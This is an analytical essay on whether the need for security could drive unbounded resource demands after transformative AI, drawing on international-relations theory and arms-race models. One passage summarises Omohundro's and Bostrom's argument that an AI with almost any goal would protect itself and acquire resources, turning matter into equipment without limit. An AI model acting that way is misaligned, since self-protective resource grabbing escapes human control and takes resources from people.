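# Security needs as a source of unbounded resource demands after transformative AI

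## Why safety may differ from other needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who write about it expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and then to industry that copies itself across the solar system and beyond. A common view is that deciding who gets the resulting resources could be fairly easy, because everyone alive could live in great comfort on a tiny fraction of them.

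Security is the need most likely to create unbounded demand for resources. A person's need for protection might grow when a neighbor gets richer, since the neighbor can buy weapons, whereas their need for food stays the same. The same applies to a state, a political faction or an AI system with its own interests to defend.

### A star for everyone

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch up with them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, holding between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure near the bottom of that range, about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. The *Cosmic endowment* entry in Arbital, an online reference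 work on AI, gives a lower figure of about 4 × 10²⁰ stars that probes could reach.

Dividing 10²¹ stars equally among 10 billion people, today's population rounded up, would give each person 100 billion stars, as many as a fair-sized galaxy. Giving each person just one star would still be generous, and would use only a hundred-billionth of the total. By Ord's figures, the expansion of space puts about that fraction out of reach every eighteen days. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so the owner of one Sun-like star would have some 30 trillion times as much power. Most stars are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, which lowers this figure by a factor of ten or a hundred but doesn't change the conclusion. Slow spacecraft also make little difference. Ord calculates that at a tenth of the speed of light, only a thousandth as much matter is reachable,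 and one star each would then use a hundred-millionth of the reachable stars.

Several writers have offered versions of this proposal. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far From Sufficient* writes that "my selfish desires get saturated almost immediately", which leaves the rest of the endowment for the welfare of other minds. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold off superintelligence until 2040, has an epilogue and a supplement on who should own space. In these, according to the critical essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, people receive claims on cosmic resources and may sell them, so some end up with many galaxies and others with few, though even the poorest are rich by 2026 standards. Scott Alexander (2026) explains the reasoning behind the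 plan in *Introducing Plan A*, writing that if AI is as powerful as its forecasters think, "there's a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the same abundance would weaken the incentive for conflict. Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources, and each values its holdings logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same. While the total stays fixed, each can gain only by taking from the other. Now let the total grow a thousandfold. A party that keeps its half gains ln 1000, or about 6.9 units of value, while one that takes 90 percent gains ln 1800, or about 7.5. Taking the larger share adds less than a tenth to the gain, and a war could forfeit all of it. Drexler acknowledges in a note that the logarithm alone does not settle the matter, since the gap between half and 90 percent is 0.6 units both before and after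 the growth. The argument depends on people making one big choice, from their present position, between a very large gain and a slightly larger one, rather than a long series of small choices.

All of this assumes that people can keep what they receive. *On owning galaxies* dismisses the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day trade for moons and galaxies, and attributes the belief that property rights will survive to a lack of imagination. A reply to the essay grants that their survival is not obvious but defends it as one scenario among many, since companies train AI to follow a written specification and have little reason to switch to an AI that would redistribute all wealth for humanity's good. A more pessimistic commenter on the *Contra* essay expects those who have more to use it to take from those who have less, either by buying favorable laws or more brazenly. If this commenter is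 even partly right, anyone who owns a star will also have to spend resources to keep it.

### Satiable, insatiable and relative needs

A satiable need can be met with a fixed amount of resources, after which more adds almost nothing. Drinking water is one example. Housing is another, though the amount can be larger, since a fortieth room does little for someone who has thirty-nine. An insatiable need has no such point. A donor who wants to cure as many sick people as possible can keep spending as long as anyone is sick. The amount required to meet a relative need depends on what others have. To see a parade from the back of a crowd, a person needs to stand higher than the people in front, and if those people bring boxes to stand on, the person needs a taller box.

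Some needs are insatiable without being relative, such as the desire for a longer life. Energy ultimately limits how long a mind can run, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The *Contra* essay argues that extra floor space soon stops mattering to a mansion's owner but extra years of life may not, and that a person with one galaxy must die roughly a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand. This is a fair objection to the view that all private wants are quickly satisfied. The generous-share proposal works best for people who would be content with an extremely long life, even if it isn't the longest one available. A neighbor's second galaxy doesn't shorten the life of someone who owns one, but it may make that person less safe.

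Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of their fellows, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them makes them superior to their fellows. He thought absolute needs could be satisfied, perhaps soon, but relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". He predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought absolute needs made up most of the economic problem and concluded that a century might solve it.

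Safety from attack fits neither of Keynes's classes of need. It depends on other people's situation, so it is not absolute in his sense, but a person can want it without wanting to feel superior. Keynes treated it instead as a condition. His prediction holds "assuming no important wars", and the essay's last pages make the pace of progress depend partly on a determination to avoid wars and civil dissensions. That was reasonable in an essay about living standards, but it means the best-known argument for the end of scarcity assumes away the need that might not end.

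Abundance far beyond what Keynes predicted would still leave some wants unmet. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning once technology had made human labor unnecessary. Schwitzgebel (2025) responds in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that even near-total control over matter could not make everyone first in a contest. Economists and philosophers call goods positional when their value depends on their owner's standing relative to others. Brighouse and Swift, quoted in Freiman's *Priority and Position*, conclude that growth cannot be relied on to help those at the bottom, because the only way to give some people more of a positional good is to give others less.

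### Wanting more for status and wanting more for safety

That conclusion does not automatically apply to security. Status and safety can both make people want more than others have, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which motive someone has. A state may maintain the largest navy in its region for prestige or because it fears invasion, and its admirals will probably cite both reasons.

Wanting to beat a rival differs from wanting to be safe from one, and the difference shows when the rival goes away. A champion with nobody left to beat has lost something, whereas a shopkeeper who pays for shutters only to protect the stock from burglars would be glad if the burglars left town, and would stop paying. Safety of this sort is an instrumental need, so the demand for it disappears if the threat does.

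Insecurity has remedies that rivalry over rank does not, because two neighbors can both be safe, at least under some conditions, while two runners cannot both come first. A reliable police force, a treaty that both sides can verify, or a wall that nobody can breach may each let people spend less on protection without giving up anything they care about. Much of the disagreement about the far future depends on how common the conditions for mutual safety are. Drexler is optimistic about both status and security. Vast resources would make low status somewhat less painful, since large gaps in wealth can coexist with a high standard of living for everyone. On security, Drexler asserts that "resources held by one actor need not threaten the security of another", and calls this claim central to the whole outlook but leaves its defense for elsewhere.

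A calculation in *Introducing Plan A* suggests that a country could become much richer but less secure. In it, the American and Chinese economies start at the same size, then grow by 150 percent and 100 percent a year, respectively. After ten years, the American economy is about nine times bigger, and Alexander writes that the United States could easily crush China. Yet China has also become about a thousand times richer. Its people could have every ordinary want met many times over, but its government would have more reason for fear than before the boom. Growth rates alone cannot establish whether a ninefold economic advantage would let one side crush the other.

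### What protection costs

The resources needed for safety depend on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to hold out against each unit an attacker spends. The defense cost ratio, k, measures this. To stop an attacker who spends 100 units, a defender must spend 10 if k is 0.1, or 200 if k is 2. Defense has the advantage whenever k is below 1, and a setting is defense-dominant when k is so far below 1 that conquest uses more resources than it gains. Stone castles once let small garrisons hold off much larger armies, until siege cannon made the walls a poor investment. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that if space is defense-dominant, each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear that a neighbor would conquer or destroy it.

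A low k does not protect everyone, though. Suppose k is 0.01 at every scale, a hundredfold advantage for the defender. The owner of one star is then safe from a neighbor with fifty. But if a hostile neighbor devoted a galaxy of 100 billion stars to attack, the owner would need a billion stars' worth of defenses, far more than the generous share that seemed absurdly large for any private want.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Hobbes described something close to it in the seventeenth century, and in the twentieth the political scientists John Herz and Robert Jervis named it and worked out when it is mild or severe. It can arise even when no one is aggressive. For example, two settlements in neighboring star systems might each build powerful lasers to deflect stray comets. Each can see that the other's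 lasers could also be used against habitats, and neither can be sure what the other intends now or will intend in a thousand years. So each builds more lasers, and this second round of building looks more threatening than the first.

Economic growth alone can set off a security race, even without weapons. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that once self-replicating industry exists, everyone who has it will race to expand as fast as possible, because anyone who falls behind will face a huge disadvantage. Factories that a country builds to get rich could also build an army. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a similar pressure well before space settlement. It suggests protecting national sovereignty after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so that other countries feel less need to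 race to build it themselves.

### Amount and share

People who worry that security is a bottomless need may have either of two things in mind, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The endowment is finite, so the resources a party devotes to security cannot grow forever. But a party whose rivals keep growing may continue to benefit from more protection until it has used everything within reach. Demand for water is different, because people clearly reach a point at which more would add almost nothing.

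Demand for security can grow without limit and still take only a small share of total resources. For example, two neighbors might each begin with one star and spend 1 percent of their resources on defense. If each expands to a thousand galaxies of 100 billion stars and still spends 1 percent, each will spend the output of a trillion stars on defense and have 99 percent left for everything else. Each would spend more on defense if the other grew again. Conversely, a need for security that can be fully met can take a large share. If an unbreakable shield requires half a star, it takes half of everything that the owner of a single star has.

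If security demands grow without limit but remain a small share of total resources, the generous-share proposal still works, but each party needs an extra allotment for security, and its total has to stay in some proportion to what its rivals hold. If security demands also take a large share, that seriously weakens both the proposal and Drexler's argument. Going from 50 to 90 percent of the cosmos adds very little comfort, but it might determine whether a party can conquer its rivals or is open to conquest by them. A party that sees the choice that way has no reason to treat the extra 40 percent as a luxury.

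## The argument that fear of rivals has no natural limit

Long before anyone worried about AI, political theorists asked why kings and states keep arming against neighbors they have no wish to attack. Their answers combine into an argument that a party will never have enough power until it dominates everyone who could threaten it:

1. No authority stands above the parties and protects them from one another.
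2. Each party can harm the others, and none can be sure what the others intend now or will intend later.
3. A party becomes safer by gaining power relative to its rivals, which makes the rivals less safe.
4. No party can tell how much power would be enough.
5. Each party puts survival ahead of anything else its resources could buy.

If all five premises hold, each party will keep trying to gain power, its rivals will do the same, and no amount of wealth will end the contest. No writer defends the argument in quite these words, though the political scientist John Mearsheimer comes close. The premises about anarchy and uncertainty describe world politics fairly well. The other three hold only under certain conditions, and most of the dispute is about how common those conditions are.

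### Hobbes on fear and power

Hobbes gave the argument its classic form in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Greed can be one cause, he argues, but even a man content with moderate power might seek more, because he has no other way to make sure of keeping what he has.

Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* explains how fear could produce this behavior. People are roughly equal in strength, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can therefore expect others to unite and take it, and the new owners will face the same danger. The most reasonable protection is to act first and master as many other people as possible. Some people also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Their neighbors, who would otherwise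 be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", must then expand too, because they could not survive for long by defense alone. A few aggressors can therefore increase what everyone needs to be safe, including people with no ambition.

Hobbes does give this process a stopping point, since a person goes on mastering others only until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him. Kings who have secured their power at home by laws and abroad by wars move on to other desires, such as fame, ease or praise. Chapter 17 adds that no fixed number of allies makes people safe. They need enough allies, "by comparison with the enemy we fear", to keep the enemy from having an advantage so obvious that it is tempted to attack. This need is purely relative, with a target that is definite at any moment but moves when the enemy grows.

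The same book describes kings as permanently in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. Yet their subjects escape the misery of people who live without a government, because the kings' armaments protect the subjects' industry. The kings' constant fear of one another still leaves enough resources for farming, building and trade. This gives some support to the claim that the demand for security keeps growing in amount, but hardly any to the claim that it takes nearly everything.

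The assumption of rough equality may not carry over to a settled galaxy. An owner of a billion stars has little to fear from the owner of one, unless the weak can combine or have an easy way to kill. Hobbes thought people always had both options, but the owners of single stars may have neither.

### Anarchy and uncertain intentions

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) argues that groups will compete for power even if none of them enjoys conquest. When groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each acquires power to escape the power of the others. This creates a security dilemma, in which each group's gains make the others less secure and lead them to seek more power. The cycle continues "since none can ever feel entirely secure".

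If nobody ever feels entirely secure, everybody would like more security, but it doesn't follow that they will devote unlimited resources to it. A homeowner is never entirely safe from fire but still buys only one or two extinguishers. Herz himself had earlier allowed that the contest could end. A biographical article, *John H. Herz*, quotes him writing in 1942 that power competition leads either to the predominance of one party or to a balance in which all "can continue to exist side by side".

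In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) took anarchy for granted and asked, "why are we not all dead?" He accepted that uncertainty about intentions never quite goes away. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighbor that is content today may become dissatisfied later. He also described how the territory a state needs to protect can expand even if the original threat does not grow. States guard what they own by controlling the land around it, and then have to guard that land too. Arthur Balfour, a British statesman, complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to hold to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways were "getting further and further away from India". An owner of star systems who wanted a buffer around each one could keep needing more territory for the same reason.

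How much the uncertainty matters depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. States are harder to destroy than people are, as Adam Smith pointed out when he told a worried friend that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbors do, and needn't match their weapons in peacetime. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Both states faced the same anarchy, but Austria demanded far more for its security. Britain, an island with stable politics, could ignore small wars on the Continent and still stop a serious aggressor once its aims were clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and might have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs.

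The number of enemies a party prepares for also matters. Jervis notes that a state can, with great effort, become able to hold off several neighbors at once, but that it is nearly impossible for every state to do so. Suppose ten equal parties each want to be safe from the other nine combined, which might spend everything they have on attack. Each party would need a defense cost ratio, k, of one-ninth or less. If k were 0.5, which is a large advantage for the defender, each could hold off only two others. Parties that insist on safety from every possible coalition therefore make demands that may be impossible to satisfy together, even where defense is easier than attack. They need much less if they can count on allies.

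### When one party's safety endangers another

Even where parties do fear each other, one party's protection need not threaten the rest. Jervis argued that this depends on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, and the other is whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. A fortress cannot march on a capital, but a tank can serve either side of a frontier. Combining the two variables gives four cases:

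| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | A security dilemma exists but is mild, and peaceful states can often all be safe. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Weapons differ by purpose** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. The nuclear example is hypothetical: both sides rely on missile submarines, but each can hunt the other's effectively. | Doubly stable. Europe could have been like this in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their own technology. |

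The argument that security demands are unbounded fits the top left case best, where a state that wants only to keep what it has must buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and its best protection may be to attack. States grow and shrink quickly, and it is hard for a state to keep its position without trying to improve it. When the defense has the advantage, the same fears produce a race that slows down. If one side adds 100 units of arms and the other can restore its safety by adding 50, the first side then needs another 25, its rival 12.5, and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If each response had to be larger than the one before, the total would grow without limit. Formal models of arms races make these conditions exact.

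Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones helps less if attack is much cheaper than defense. If a peaceful state cannot afford purely defensive forces, it may buy offensive ones even though they will frighten its neighbors. The offense-defense balance therefore has more effect on the size of the demand than the ability to distinguish weapons does, though that ability matters more for whether peaceful states can recognize each other.

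Both variables work partly through what leaders believe, and leaders have often been wrong. Before 1914, most European decision makers expected the next war to be quick and decisive, as Bismarck's had been, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. According to Jervis, if the combatants had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, without making each other less safe. After the war, Britain and France expected the defense to keep its advantage, but German armored attacks overcame it. Future rivals that cannot test their weapons on each other without starting a war might also arm heavily against an attack that could never succeed.

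Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the premise that a party's safety always depends on its relative power. No state can defend itself against a full nuclear attack, but a state that can still retaliate after being hit has little need to. Jervis wrote in 1978 that the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, most of it on redundant systems. If the Soviet Union spent heavily on trying to destroy American missiles first, the United States could offset this by spending much less to protect them. Submarines that the enemy could not find would in effect put a limit on how many missiles each side needed, because each would need only enough to deter an attack, however many the other side had.

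Two objections complicate this. The size of an arsenal might signal a country's resolve, so a government that lets its rival pull ahead could look weak. A side with more missiles might also fight a slow, limited nuclear war, wearing down the other's forces without provoking an attack on its own cities. Jervis replied that both dangers depend heavily on what governments believe, and that the United States could weaken these beliefs by consistently calling the beliefs mad. That may be right, but governments that think superiority matters will keep paying for it. Deterrence of this kind also protects the homeland much better than it protects distant allies and interests.

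### How much power is enough

Realists, the political scientists who explain world politics mainly by power and the lack of a world government, disagree about the limits of fear. Defensive realists, led by Kenneth Waltz, think a sensible state wants only a limited amount of power, while offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, think it wants as much as it can get.

*What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) sets out Mearsheimer's five assumptions before criticizing them. He assumes that no government rules over states, that great powers have some means of attack, that no state can be sure what others intend, that survival is the primary goal of great powers, and that they pursue it rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that the best way to survive is to be the most powerful state in the system, so a great power should seek hegemony, which means dominating all the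 others.

Waltz had written that sensible leaders seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. According to Snyder's *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), Mearsheimer finds this unpersuasive because the appropriate amount is hard to estimate and an amount that is enough today may not be enough later. A state that could dominate its rivals now would remove the risk of a future shortfall. This reasoning gets stronger over longer periods, because a government can guess who its rivals will be over the next twenty years but not over the next billion.

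Even so, Mearsheimer's states limit their expansion. *The Best Defense*, a review of his book in The National Interest, explains that a state bidding for hegemony wants to be militarily unchallengeable by any state "capable enough, and close enough" to threaten it. Mearsheimer thinks that in practice oceans make world hegemony almost impossible, so a great power settles for dominating its own region and tries to stop anyone else from dominating theirs. It always wants more power, but much of the time it doesn't seek it, because it expands only when the benefits exceed the costs and waits when its rivals block it. Snyder quotes a 1990 article in which Mearsheimer says that the costs of expansion "usually outrun the benefits before domination is achieved".

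Defensive realists think that seeking dominance is usually a mistake because it creates the danger it is supposed to remove. Mearsheimer told Booth, Wheeler and Williams (2006), in *Conversations in International Relations*, that in Waltz's theory the other great powers will gang up on one that gets too greedy and crush it. Later defensive realists such as Stephen Van Evera went further, arguing that war is hardly ever worthwhile. Charles Glaser, writing in GW Research (2012), calls it a "grave mistake" to consider only power. Great distances, especially across water, make a state harder to attack, and nuclear weapons can let it deter a much richer rival. A state with these protections can stop arming well before it matches its rivals.

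The historical record partly supports both sides. Slenzok points out that four of the five bids for hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses failed miserably: those of Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbors were exceptionally weak. Hegemony may be very safe once achieved, but trying to achieve it has usually been dangerous. Five cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but in the failed bids other great powers combined against the contender, as Waltz would expect.

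Mearsheimer draws a different lesson from the same wars. In the interview with Booth and colleagues, he said that his theory expects great powers to make such attempts, whereas Waltz has to treat them as foolishness and explain them with a separate theory of foreign policy. He allowed that defensive realism may be good advice but thought it described state behavior poorly. He raised the same objection in *Security Studies* to a 2010 book by Glaser, calling its theory normative rather than explanatory. The five cases support defensive realists on how much power safety requires, and Mearsheimer on how much some great powers have tried to get. In the far future, cautious parties might stop at what safety requires, but a single party that overreaches could force the rest to spend more.

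Snyder finds it puzzling that Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories diverge so far, because Waltz would accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's assumptions. He traces the difference to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers place a very high value on security. Security can be treated as the probability that nobody will attack a state's core interests over some period. A state should then buy more power as long as the added security is worth more than whatever else the money could buy. Waltz expects the returns to diminish until further purchases are no longer worthwhile. Mearsheimer seems to expect them to increase, since a state with a marked advantage has both the means and the incentive to press on. Slenzok goes further, arguing that Mearsheimer's offensive realism works only if national survival is an absolute goal, one that a state would never trade for anything else.

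A state has to survive in order to do anything else, which is a good reason to value survival highly, but not to value a tiny improvement in the odds of survival above everything that survival makes possible. Jervis treats states as differing in how much they will give up for added security. In the 1920s, France gave up more for safety than Britain did. It kept a larger army and moved faster against Germany, and may have worsened the hostility it feared.

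### The argument from certainty

Writers on AI have separately argued that a modest goal can produce unlimited demands even without a rival. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both would help them achieve it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies a similar idea to a goal that seems easy to complete. An AI whose only aim is to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, since it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. It could therefore keep turning matter into equipment for checking, each addition reducing the remaining doubt a little. Similarly, a person who wanted only to live safely around one star could keep adding defenses, backup copies and monitoring equipment to reduce the remaining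 risk.

Suppose that a party with r units of protection survives with probability 1 − e⁻ʳ, where e is about 2.718. The chance of destruction is then e⁻ʳ, and each extra unit cuts it by about 63 percent. This chance is 37 percent with one unit, 0.7 percent with five, about 1 in 22,000 with ten, and about 1 in 485 million with twenty. The benefit of adding slightly more protection is also proportional to e⁻ʳ, so it never reaches zero, and the argument from certainty is correct on this point.

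The need for protection has no strict maximum, but in practice it can be satisfied, because the benefit of each further unit soon falls below any fixed amount the party must give up for it. Let V be the value of surviving, c the value of what the party gives up for each unit, and r the number of units it already has. The party should stop when V × e⁻ʳ equals c, which happens at r = ln(V/c). Someone who owned 100 billion stars, valued survival as much as all of them together, and had to give up one star for each unit would stop after giving up about 25 stars. If they valued survival a thousand times more, they would give up only about seven more.

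The result depends on how quickly protection reduces the danger. If the chance of destruction fell much more slowly, as 1/(1 + r), the same owner would stop at about 316,000 stars instead of 25, which is still only about three millionths of the estate.

The conclusion would change if an agent gave up nothing by using more resources for security. Bostrom's paperclip maker has no other use for matter, so even a tiny benefit would justify using more. Such an agent would take everything it could reach, though it might stop if taking more were risky. If each additional unit carried a one-in-a-billion chance of provoking a fatal war, an agent that cared only about survival would do best to stop at about 21 units. Defensive realists make the same point about overreach, but it doesn't apply to an agent with no one to provoke.

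A rival's growth can raise the amount of defense an agent needs without limit. Suppose one unit of protection now takes a hundredth of the resources the rival devotes to attack, and a 99.9 percent chance of survival takes 6.9 units. If the rival devotes the output of 100 stars to attack, the defender needs the output of about seven. If the rival devotes the output of 100,000 stars, the defender needs about 6,900. A defender that has also grown a thousandfold can meet this need with the same share of its resources as before, but one that hasn't grown may not have enough. So the desire for certainty produces a large and lasting demand only when an agent has no other use for its resources or faces a rival that keeps growing.

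### Drexler's reply from abundance

Drexler's reply, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is that enough growth makes a larger share not worth fighting for. The table shows what Drexler's two parties, which begin with equal halves, would gain or lose on a logarithmic scale under three sizes of the total:

| Total resources compared with today | Party keeps half | Party takes 90 percent | Party is left with 10 percent |
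|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50 percent larger | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times larger | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

If total resources grow by 50 percent, they can be divided so that both parties gain, but taking 90 percent is still worth more than twice as much as keeping half. If they grow a thousandfold, even a party left with a tenth is far better off than it is now. Drexler adds that some desires can be fully satisfied and that many people can use the same information at once, which further reduces the reasons to fight.

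This argument depends mostly on the risk that a war would destroy the gains. Suppose a party with 50 percent of resources could try to seize 90 percent, but would end up with 10 percent if it failed. With logarithmic values, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 27 percent, both before and after the thousandfold growth. If failure would instead destroy the growth and leave the party with only what it has today, the highest acceptable chance of failure drops to about 8 percent. Abundance therefore gives a party much stronger reason to avoid a war that would destroy the growth than one that would only redistribute it.

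The model also measures what resources are worth for purposes other than defense. A party that holds 90 percent has nine times its rival's resources whether the total is one planet or a thousand galaxies. Drexler's argument depends on a single large choice, but the spiral that Herz described consists of many small ones, and at each step a party may look only at the danger of falling behind.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges part of this problem. Drexler writes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", and connects it to security among unequal parties. He concludes that defensive stability "can be established despite asymmetric resource distribution", but presents no model, weapon or historical case to support this, though he says the topic needs further investigation.

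The claim is plausible for moderate inequality. If a party with 10 percent of all resources faces one with 90 percent that might spend everything on attack, it can hold out when k is at most one-ninth. A party with 1 percent needs k to be at most about one-hundredth, and one star facing a galaxy of 100 billion needs it to be at most about one in 100 billion. The real requirements could be less strict, because an attacker would rarely spend everything and the weaker party might have allies. However, growth does not relax them if the parties' shares stay the same.

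Jervis gives Drexler some support. When the defense is dominant, small states can hold off larger ones or make the losses from conquest outweigh the gains. But Jervis's claim that a strong enough defense makes aggression almost impossible applies to states of roughly equal size. Nuclear deterrence is the better precedent for very unequal parties, since a poor state with a few weapons that survive a first strike can threaten a rich one with losses that no conquest would justify. To deter the owner of a galaxy in the same way, the owner of one star would need a means of inflicting severe damage that could survive an attack by an enemy with billions of times its resources.

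## Mathematical models of arming against a rival

Simple mathematical models can show the conditions under which an arms race stops. They also show how the cost of security changes as everyone gets richer, which is harder to see from a verbal argument. The models are too crude to predict actual spending, but they show which assumptions about weapons and rivals lead to security needs that economic growth can satisfy.

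### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His best-known model, which Smith (2020) reviews in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes two countries that react to each other. If x and y are what they spend on arms each year, then

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

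dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's spending changes. The terms with a and b represent each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms with m and n represent fatigue, the pressure to cut back from the burden of a country's own arms. The constants g and h represent grievances, which push a country to arm even against a disarmed neighbor.

Spending stops changing when both rates are zero, at x = (ah + ng)/(mn − ab), with a matching formula for y. The race settles there only if mn is greater than ab, so fatigue has to outweigh reaction. Suppose m, n, g and h all equal 1, and both countries react equally strongly. Starting from no arms at all, each country's spending would develop like this:

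| Reaction rate (a = b) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 50 years | Final level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 17 | 1,474 | none |

At reaction rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the need for security can be satisfied, though doing so costs five times as much at the higher rate. At 1.1, the need has no limit. But spending after two years is similar at 0.9 and 1.1, so a government could be in a runaway arms race for some time without knowing it.

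Even a runaway race can take a shrinking share of resources if the economy grows faster than arms spending. With reaction rates of 1.1, spending eventually grows by about 10 percent a year. If the economy starts at 100 and doubles every year, as China's does in Alexander's calculation, arms take about 0.5 percent of it after one year and less than 0.02 percent after ten. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, arms take all of it after about 30 years. Richardson's equations have no budget limit, so something outside them, such as bankruptcy or war, would have to end the race.

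Growth could also turn a stable arms race into a runaway one. Suppose fatigue depends on the share of income spent on arms. Each warship is then only a tenth as burdensome to a country that has become ten times richer. If both countries in the example grew this much, m and n would fall from 1 to 0.1, and reaction rates of 0.5 would now produce a runaway race.

Additional rivals also make a race less stable. Smith notes that three countries can be in an unstable race even if every pair of them would settle. Suppose fatigue is 1 and each country reacts to each of the others at a rate of 0.6. Two countries would settle, but three would not, because each would react to its two rivals at a combined rate of 1.2, which exceeds fatigue. For a race among N equal countries with fatigue of 1 to settle, the reaction rate to each rival must be below 1/(N − 1).

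Slow reactions are another source of instability. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that a race with a stable resting point can begin to oscillate once delays pass a critical length, and attributes such delays to bureaucracy, intelligence and logistics. Rivals in different star systems would also have to wait years for news of each other. In Richardson's linear equations, if mn exceeds ab, delayed information about a rival makes the race settle more slowly but doesn't stop it from settling. The race can become unstable if countries are also slow to respond to the burden of their own arms.

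The evidence for the model is thin. Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support. But Smith points out that pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, could have produced the same growth without any reaction to a rival. Most surveys of later work find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern appears to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. The model is more useful for showing that a small change in how rivals react to each other can decide whether a race ends than for forecasting particular races.

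### A contest over everything both sides produce

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Economists have since modeled parties that weigh the alternatives and buy arms only when the arms are worth more than what they could produce instead. In Jack Hirshleifer's version, each party divides its resources between production and fighting, and the balance of force determines who gets the combined output.

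Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) derive the result in *Economics of Conflict*. Two equal parties each have resources R. Party 1 spends F₁ on arms and uses the rest for production, and party 2 does the same with F₂. Party 1's chance of winning everything is

p₁ = F₁ᵈ / (F₁ᵈ + F₂ᵈ)

Here d measures how decisive superior force is. A party with twice its rival's arms wins 52 percent of the time if d is 0.1, 67 percent if d is 1, and 94 percent if d is 4. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War made force more decisive than it had been with the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

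Party 1 can expect to receive p₁ × (2R − F₁ − F₂). It adds arms until another unit would cost as much as it gains. When both parties have the same arms, F, the steps are:

1. An extra unit of arms raises party 1's chance of winning by d/(4F).
2. The prize is the joint output, 2(R − F), so the extra unit is worth d(R − F)/(2F).
3. The extra unit also reduces the joint output by one unit. Party 1 would have expected to receive half of that, so its cost is 1/2.
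4. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives d(R − F) = F, and therefore F/R = d/(1 + d).

The arming share, d/(1 + d), does not depend on R. If d is 1 and each party has 100 units, each spends 50 on arms and expects to receive 50. If both become a thousand times richer, each spends 50,000 on arms, which is still half.

Both would be better off with fewer arms, but neither can safely cut back alone. If each spent only 10, each would receive 90. Either could then raise its spending to 20 and expect about 113, two-thirds of a joint output of 170. When each spends 50, neither gains by changing its spending alone. Each receives 50, and a party that spent 40 or 60 would receive about 49.

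With N equal parties all fighting over one joint output, the same calculation gives an arming share of d(N − 1)/(1 + d(N − 1)):

| Decisiveness (d) | Two parties | Ten parties |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |

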